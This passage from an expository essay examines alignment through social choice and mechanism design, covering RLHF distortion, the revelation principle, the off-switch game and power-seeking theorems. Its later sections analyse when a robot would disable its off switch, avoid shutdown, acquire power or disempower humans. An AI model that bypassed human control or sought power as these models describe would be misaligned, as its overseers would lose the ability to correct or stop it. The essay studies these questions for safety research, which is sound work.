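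For the same reason, the mistake does the raters little harm here, and the theorem does not measure how often worse mistakes occur. Ge and colleagues emphasize that their results are theoretical. They also proved that with weighted sums, any rule based only on majority verdicts must sometimes violate unanimity. Switching to Copeland's rule therefore does not solve the problem, although they constructed a more complicated rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities.

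Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that the failure persists when the weighted sums are replaced with polynomials of any fixed degree or with small neural networks. They restored unanimity for weighted sums by changing the data, under idealized conditions in which the compared pairs differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often. This second result is more useful to developers than the original impossibility, because developers choose which responses to compare. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting algorithm instead, which reduced violations on synthetic and real data but did not eliminate them.

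### How much average utility the method can lose

The grants example shows that RLHF can miss the response with the highest average utility, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on the loss. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's *distortion* is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

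(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. More reliable raters make the problem worse, because a rater who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is.

The 2.5 comes from an example in which about 2.5 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. With β at 5, users split evenly in every comparison, because the small group almost always chooses the special response when it is offered and the rest choose almost at random. Yet the special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other. When there are many responses, a method can identify the special one only by chance.

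Without a limit on how far training can change the chatbot, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this minimum, or 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, it is at least about twice the minimum. An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum by dropping Arrow's requirement of a ranking and looking for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

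With the five raters, Nash learning always gives A, which beats both rivals, while RLHF gives B. B has the higher average utility if A's three supporters only slightly prefer it to B and the other two strongly prefer B, but A has the higher average if those strengths are reversed. So Nash learning's better worst-case guarantee doesn't make it better for every set of raters.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that scores can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that a cycle is almost certain with three or more raters and many responses. This second result assumes that raters' rankings are partly random, so raters who broadly agree could have far fewer cycles.

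In practice, developers also penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their example depends on raters mostly comparing responses with one the chatbot hardly ever gives. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) predicts that the Borda count will do better without this mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the chatbot gives, though nobody has yet proved how much better. A developer therefore has reason to collect comparisons between responses the chatbot is likely to give.

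Asking each rater for more comparisons can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater, instead of one, can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population if those preferences have a simple enough structure. This is the second way out of Arrow's theorem, because the mix gives some information about how strongly people feel.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that society needs a single ranking, as it does when everyone must live under the same law, but a chatbot can give different users different answers. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. No single policy averages more than 0.5, but a policy tailored to each half averages 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe an algorithm that, given enough comparisons,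 achieves the minimum distortion for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Tailoring helps only if group membership predicts what people like. Brodkey and colleagues proved that when it doesn't, the worst case is no better than with a single policy.

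## Tracing the effects of private information: mechanism design and the off-switch game

Voters can gain by submitting a false ranking only because nobody else can see their true one. Economists faced the same problem of private information in a dispute about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could replace the market. It would announce prices, instruct the managers of state firms to treat those prices as fixed, and raise the price of anything in short supply. Friedrich Hayek replied that the knowledge the board would need, such as which machine is idle or which supplier delivers late, is scattered among millions of people, and that no board could collect it.

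Leonid Hurwicz defined a *mechanism* broadly enough to cover both a market and a planning board. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes it as a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages people might send. Once economists assume what people want and believe, they can work out the outcomes each rule would produce and compare them. In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if each person does best by reporting honestly when everyone else does too.

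Hurwicz's definition exposes an unstated assumption in Lange's plan, that managers will obey the board. A manager who buys much of the country's steel can lower its price by ordering less than her factory needs, so she has a reason to disobey. Hayek doubted that scattered knowledge could reach the planners. The definition lets economists also ask whether the people who have that knowledge would want to send it.

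### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to examine each of the countless ways to arrange a negotiation. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same outcomes just by asking people for their private information.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the idea of the proof. Suppose a buyer and a seller are in equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Then add a mediator who asks each of them in confidence what the object is worth to them, works out what each would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. A trader who lies only makes the mediator act as if the object were worth something else to them. This can't benefit the trader, who could have acted the same way in the original game and would have gained nothing by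 it.

For example, suppose each trader names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. If each trader's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this game has an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with value 0.3 asks for 0.45, a buyer with value 0.9 offers 0.68, and they trade at about 0.57. In the honest version, they report 0.3 and 0.9, and the mediator uses the same formulas to calculate the ask and the offer, so the price is the same.

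The proof uses little more than the definition of equilibrium, so the result comes close to relabeling. But it shows that no form of haggling, however clever, can beat every honest procedure, which a sensible person might have doubted. According to the Nobel Prize (2007) summary, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists had extended it by 1979. They could then find the best honest mechanism for a problem and convert it into a more realistic one.

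### Do bargainers reach every worthwhile trade?

An informal claim often credited to the economist Ronald Coase is that people who can bargain freely will make every trade that benefits them both. If a trade would create a gain, they only have to agree on how to share it. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this fails under the following premises:

- Each trader knows their own value for the object but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
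- Each value could lie anywhere in some range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Either trader can refuse to take part if they expect to lose.
- No outsider adds money.
- The traders care only about their average gain, not about risk.

Under these conditions, no bargaining game has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

To see why, suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. By the revelation principle, we need to consider only procedures in which traders do best by reporting their values honestly. Suppose one such procedure makes every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value 0.80 could claim a value of 0.79. She would then trade as often, and pay as much, as a real 0.79 buyer, but each purchase would be worth 0.01 more to her. For honesty to be her best choice, her expected gain must therefore exceed the 0.79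 buyer's by at least 0.01 times that buyer's chance of trading. Adding up these steps from 0 to b gives a buyer with value b an expected gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

Sellers need an average of 1/6 for the same reason, so together the traders must expect at least 1/3. But the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is only 1/6. An outsider could pay the missing 1/6, but this subsidy would equal the entire average gain from trade.

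Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its average gain is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. The game of naming prices and splitting the difference already achieves this maximum, so no change to its rules could raise the average gain. For example, a seller with value 0.5 asks for 0.58 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.1.

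Defenders of Coase can reply that he meant bargaining without transaction costs. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats private information as one of those costs. This saves the claim, but if anything that prevents a trade counts as a transaction cost, no failed trade could contradict it. The theorem identifies one such cost and measures it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found that their theorem depends on a premise that is easy to overlook, which is that each trader's possible values form a range without gaps. Suppose instead that the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and each is equally likely. The rule "sell at a price of 2 if both agree" then makes every worthwhile trade and gives nobody a reason to lie. If we spread even a tiny probability over both full ranges, efficient trade becomes impossible again, but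 trading at 2 still captures nearly all the gains, so the impossibility hardly matters.

### When honesty is obviously the best policy

These results assume that people find their best strategy. In the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, only about 1 applicant in 10,000 could gain by submitting a false ranking. Yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 17 per cent of applicants in a survey said they had submitted one. In a paid experiment that used the same algorithm, 23 per cent of medical students submitted a false ranking.

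Theorists had long suspected that people find some mechanisms in which honesty is the best strategy easier to understand than others. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) formalizes this suspicion. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a person could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of continuing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy.

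Suppose a bidder values an object at $10. In a *second-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding $10 is best whatever the others do, but it isn't obviously best, because a bid of $11 might win the object for $5, while a bid of $10 might lose. The bidder has to notice that whenever $11 wins at $5, so does $10. In an *ascending auction*, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and staying in until $10 is obviously best. At a price of $7, for example, quitting yields nothing, and staying in until $10 can't lose money. Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone can recognize as best without comparing the alternatives case by case.

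Standard theory predicts the same behaviour in both auctions, while Li's definition suggests people will make fewer mistakes in the ascending one. He tested this on 144 students in groups of four. They played the ordinary auctions and an unfamiliar kind in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bidder by a random amount. They also played a game in which they either submitted rankings of four cash prizes or took turns picking one. He later ran the prize game once, with 404 people, for twelve times the money.

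| Measure of error | Honesty best, but not obviously | Honesty obviously best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction, average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize game, share of games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |
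| Prize game played once, share with the wrong outcome | 40% | 8% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. For comparison, the winner of an ordinary auction would have earned about $4 with honest bidding.

The definition predicted the direction of each of these differences, and most theorems in this field predict less. The cause of the differences is less certain, because bidders in the ascending auction also watched a price clock and saw how many rivals remained. Later experimenters separated these features and found that the clock and the news of rivals leaving accounted for most of the improvement. Letting people bid as the price rose, which is what makes honest bidding the obvious choice, added little.

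In *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*, Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) had groups of five people exchange objects under four procedures. The only obviously strategy-proof procedure gave the most efficient results but not the most consistently honest behaviour, and they call their evidence mixed. They also cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which making it obvious that honesty was the best strategy helped little, and giving people feedback as they chose helped more.

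Li acknowledged that his definition captures only one kind of simplicity. By that definition, any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to tick the right answers, however hard they are to find.

A simple mechanism can also achieve nearly as much as the best one. In the trading problem with values from 0 to 1, a fixed price of 1/2 makes honesty the obvious best choice for both traders, since each only has to accept or refuse. It yields an average gain of 1/8, which is eight-ninths of the 9/64 achieved by the best possible bargaining game.

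### Why an uncertain robot waits

Buyers and sellers lie because they want different things. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot and the human both want whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act immediately and bypass its off switch, turn itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the switch.

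A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth U in the first case and 0 in the second. This is never less than either U or 0, so on average waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

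We can replace the robot with someone buying a used car. The car is worth 10 more than its price with probability 0.6 and 10 less with probability 0.4, so buying it without an inspection has an expected gain of 2. If a perfectly reliable mechanic inspects it for free, the buyer buys it only if it is good, which raises the expected gain to 6. This is an example of the older theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to that theorem.

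When the human is rational, the main theorem of "The Off-Switch Game" relabels a result about information, much as Mishra's theorem relabeled Arrow's. The paper's new idea was to model the off switch as a source of information. Earlier models had treated a shutdown as something that happens to the robot. If the human presses the switch at random, her decision carries no information about U, so the robot can't do better by waiting for it than by choosing the better of acting and shutting down.

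### Humans who make mistakes

A car buyer who doubts the mechanic can ignore the report, but a robot that has waited cannot ignore the human, because she controls the switch. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the usual argument that free information does no harm because the agent can ignore it, and shows that this guarantee can fail if the agent has to respond to the information.

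Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4. At 40 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting. Above that rate, the robot does better by disabling the switch. The car buyer would lose nothing by hearing from a mechanic who erred that often, because he could still buy the car whatever the mechanic said.

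More generally, if the action is good with probability q and the stakes are equal, waiting beats acting only when the human's probability of error, e, is less than 1 − q, the probability that acting is a mistake. A robot that is 99 per cent confident will wait only for a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Unequal stakes can change this threshold a great deal. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, the robot should wait unless the human errs more than about a third of the time. So a confident robot can still have reason to leave its off switch alone, provided it accounts for the small chance of a disaster.

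Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They again found that the robot waits when it is uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. To illustrate the opposite case, they describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where there is no reason to give the child an off switch.

A designer might try to make the robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, this made the robot less useful to the human, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes inefficient. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for asking. In the example with a perfectly rational human,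 waiting is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot will act without permission if the penalty exceeds 4.

### Robots that do not want to learn

Another premise is that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. Thornley's theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that the prospects are worse for agents with other goals.

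Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that even a robot with the right aim might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximize expected utility using a single set of probabilities, and it can fail for agents that decide in other ways.

Suppose we change the example so that the robot knows only that the human's error rate is between 0 and 50 per cent, and it judges each option by the worst case. Acting is worth 2 whatever the error rate, while waiting could be worth as little as 1, so the robot acts. A robot that instead assumed an average error rate of 25 per cent would value waiting at 3.5, so it would wait. In this example, the more cautious rule leads the robot to bypass human control.

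### Robots with private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. This assumption is least plausible for the powerful systems that worry people most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal, the rational human and the robot's option to ask permission without penalty, but gives each side information the other lacks.

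In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
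| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the robot runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0. Her responses stay the same, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So under the best joint plan, the robot acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though both want the same thing.

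Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision at no loss. This explains the original result, in which the human was the better-informed side. They also found that a robot should sometimes wait less often when the human learns more, contrary to what the theorem suggests. Their counterexample adds a version 1.1 and changes the payoffs. When the human can see only whether her system is version 1.x or 2.0, the best plan is for the robot always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the full version number, a new plan becomes possible in which the robot waits for only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

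Letting the robot send a few messages can have the same effect. In one family of examples, a single extra message turns a robot that always waits into one that almost never does. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Their robots bypass the human only when doing so raises the payoff that both are maximizing, so the result is alarming mainly if that payoff omits something she cares about.

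This version taught more about deference than the original theorem did. It shows, with a table of six payoffs, that a better-informed human does not always get more deference. Someone who understood the original game could easily have assumed otherwise. Anyone who accepted the off switch as a source of information could have inferred the original theorem from a familiar result, although the limit on human error was a useful addition.

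Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem accomplished more than either, because it covers every possible set of bargaining rules and measures the loss. It also shows how much the off-switch results depend on the robot and the human sharing a goal. If the robot in the file example could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. With a shared goal, it would have no reason to lie. A buyer and a seller have different goals, so they can exchange as many messages as they like and still fail to make trades that would benefit both. An AI system whose goals differ from its user's is more like the buyer and seller, so giving it more ways to report what it knows may not make it safe to rely on the reports.

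## Counting goals: theorems about power-seeking

The robot in the off-switch game shares the human's goals. Most worries about shutdown concern machines with other goals, and the usual argument is that it hardly matters which goals those are. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would nearly all want to survive, gather resources and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom reasoned that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

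Thorstad denies that the second part follows from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Even the first part is vague without a way to count goals.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied a way to count them. They worked with Markov decision processes and defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

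POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience, since a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value. V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

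Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays off and collects the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot in a doorway can enter either the kitchen or the office and stay there. It collects the better of two draws, so its power is 2/3. With three rooms to choose from, its power would be 3/4.

Power in this sense depends on the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues admit this can sound odd, because some policy has you picking the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery.

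### Shuffling the rewards

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most of them" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start with, at least as many shuffles support the claim as oppose it, so "most" can mean exactly half.

Let a robot choose between switching itself off and going through a door that leads to the kitchen and the office. It stays for ever wherever it ends up, and it cares only about that. If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

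| Off | Kitchen | Office | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | door |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | door |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | door |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | door |

The door is best in four cases out of six. The general proof works without listing the cases. Whenever "off" is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the door best, so each case where "off" is best has a matching case where the door is best.

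The theorems extend this swap to larger environments. One set of futures *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. The first theorem applies when the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another. The first state then has at least as much power as the second under most reward functions. The second theorem is a similar result about actions. The action that leads to the larger set of futures is optimal at least as often as the other, provided the agent can't reach those futures some other way.

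These conditions are hard to satisfy. Turner and colleagues' main result is a version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which requires comparing only the places where an agent can end up. Shutdown is usually a single state that an agent can never leave, and most environments offer many other places to end up, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

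People rarely mention patience when they make the informal argument, but an impatient agent need not behave this way. A robot that looks only one step ahead compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the doorway, and each is equally likely to be higher. When all the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the door is best with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which rises from 1/2 for a robot with no patience (γ = 0) to 2/3 as its patience becomes unlimited (γ approaches 1).

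Turner and colleagues prove that an optimal agent need not seek power. In an example with the same numbers as theirs, a patient robot can go to the lobby, where it can stay or carry on to the kitchen and then the office, or it can take a shortcut straight to the kitchen. The lobby has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because all three rooms are still available from there. But the shortcut is better whenever the kitchen or the office has the highest reward, which is two times in three. Power-seeking is therefore not part of the definition of optimality, so the theorem passes the first test for relabeling.

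Whether the result is alarming depends on the example. The same theorem suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it would leave the robot with fewer options.

### Dividing "off" into four

The model changes if the robot can choose which of four coloured lights to leave glowing when it switches off. The robot is off whichever light it chooses, but the model now has six end states, and only two of them are behind the door. The best state is behind the door in a third of all shuffles, down from two thirds, so most reward functions now favour switching off.

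Thorstad makes this point with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers could remove the danger by telling agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument relied on that number.

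Turner answered a similar challenge by arguing that nobody can invent the states, because once engineers have decided what an agent observes and which actions it can take, the environment determines the rest. He accepted that the theorems therefore predict no tendency to seek power in a chatbot whose states are just the text so far and which can always add more, since it has equally many futures whatever it writes. This is a good reply to someone who multiplies states on paper, but it doesn't rule out an engineer actually installing four coloured lights.

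A defender could also accept the first option but argue that the danger remains. An agent that loves counting sheep has a reason to stop people from cutting the power to Dreamland. Thorstad's model omits this reason because nothing in the model can interrupt the dream.

The second option is more damaging. Real goals give similar rewards to similar states. If a robot's goal is to deliver coffee, it doesn't matter which light the robot leaves on, and no sensible variation of that goal would give a large reward for the green light and none for the blue. Shuffling treats such a goal as being as plausible as any other.

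### Goals an agent could have had

Thorstad next objects that the share of shuffles favouring an action doesn't show how likely an actual agent is to take it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, so half of the shuffles favour robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, three quarters of the shuffles favour a crime. Yet he is no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and moral learning, not from a shuffle. He expects the same of an AI system that learns its values from reasonably good training.

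Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They grant in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. They add that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever the theorem's conditions hold. That is a reasonable starting assumption about an unknown agent, but the people who train an agent know a good deal about it.

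### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad calls his remaining objection *premise shifting*. The argument that AI could end in catastrophe requires agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems only show that agents avoid shutdown. He thinks this result is relevant later in the argument, as an answer to the objection that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over, and doesn't show that a system would try to take over in the first place.

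Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Their theorems don't directly support this, because a state in their model has no parts, so nothing in it corresponds to money or to another person. Seeking power, as they define it, is also compatible with any goal, including saving the whales.

They did call it a conjecture, and they warned that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The objection also doesn't address a smaller worry. People who deploy an unreliable system usually count on being able to turn it off, and a system that prevented this could do a lot of harm without trying to rule anyone.

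### Optimal policies and trained agents

In an online discussion with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more basic criticism, that it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. An optimal human, he suggested, would probably be born already knowing vast amounts, which tells us nothing about how real people behave. Turner compared his model to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that researchers can gradually make more realistic. Ngo replied that assuming optimality was like giving the cow infinite weight, so that it would swallow the hill instead of rolling down it. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say useful things about AlphaStar, a program that plays it, such as that it wouldn't take over the world.

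Ngo also doubted that the goals agents learn would resemble the reward functions used to train them. Neural networks might learn rules of conduct easily but long-term planning only with great difficulty. In that case, agents could do well under almost any reward function without seeking power.

Turner disagreed, but later wrote that he had been very wrong to do so and that the mistake had made his work much less useful. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post introducing the theorems, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for agents that plan using goals they represent internally.

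By then he had already found a version that doesn't assume optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that makes decisions according to an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways if each setting that makes it favour A has n shuffled versions that make it favour B, and no two of these versions coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that among the shuffles of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the table above, n is 2 because each of the two cases that favour "off" leads to two that favour the door.

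The proof is a simple counting argument and does not require the agent to be intelligent. In one example, Pac-Man's decision depends on a number from 1 to 6, and he runs into a ghost only if the number is 1. This procedure is retargetable, and five of the six numbers keep him alive. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable. So the earlier theorems required agents that someone could redirect, but did not require their most criticized premise, that agents behave optimally.

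The same theorem can still support opposite predictions about the same move, depending on what the settings describe. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the settings attach rewards to moves, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down. If they attach rewards to final outcomes, and every other move is fatal, most settings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more outcomes.

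Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. They imagine rewarding an agent for the items it holds at the end of this game. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any reward of this kind. Changing the reward could redirect a better algorithm, which might stay in the first room to collect a key when keys are worth more than swords, and leave to find a sword when swords are worth more.

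Developers plausibly want training methods they can use for many tasks. But they also choose the task, and the theorem only counts how many settings lead to each result.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received during training, and assumed that it learns one of these. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This is the best available reply to Thorstad's point about shuffled goals, because training rules out many of the shuffles. It does not establish how a goal extends to situations that training did not cover. Many goals may fit the same training data, but a learning method can be much more likely to produce some of them, as with the agent that learned to move right instead of towards the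 coin.

### Power without reward functions

Other theorems make detailed assumptions about the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, modelled an agent that moves resources between regions according to fixed rules. Thorstad extends his criticism to their model in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025) looks for a version with as few assumptions as possible in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

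Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. At each point it has a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about by following some strategy. An agent has more power when this set is larger. Tarsney then imagines a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility but whose goals are almost unknown to us. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

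He compares four meanings of "larger":

| What the more powerful position offers | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | more likely to choose it |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | certain to choose it |
| A copy of what the other offers, with the outcomes relabelled, and perhaps more | at least as likely to choose it |
| Such a copy, with room to improve in every direction | more likely to choose it |

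The first two rows are close to the theorem about free information, since an agent can always ignore an option it doesn't want. J. Dmitri Gallow had warned that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is a tautology and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary but points out that any agent with goals would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for a position that is more powerful in the second sense.

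The third row shows why extra options may not matter. Suppose one position gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second position contains a copy of the first with A and B swapped, plus an additional lottery. But an agent that prefers A to B will take the first position and one that prefers B to A will take the second, so the two positions are equally likely to be chosen.

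Real choices rarely fit any row, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, while the other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

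An agent that is happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

The difficulty shrinks if one option is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find that attractive unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up a lot to try for it. The theorems are therefore more informative about a machine with a good chance of controlling everything than about one that has rivals of similar strength.

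Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer. This additional premise fills part of the gap Thorstad found between seeking power and disempowering people.

Gallow's results are weaker than Bostrom's claim. He also supposed that an agent's desires are random, and found that rational agents then lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Thorstad reports two further reasons for caution from Gallow's work. Disempowering humanity might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent can prefer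 to keep its options without trying to make them as secure as possible.

### The premise that carries the conclusion

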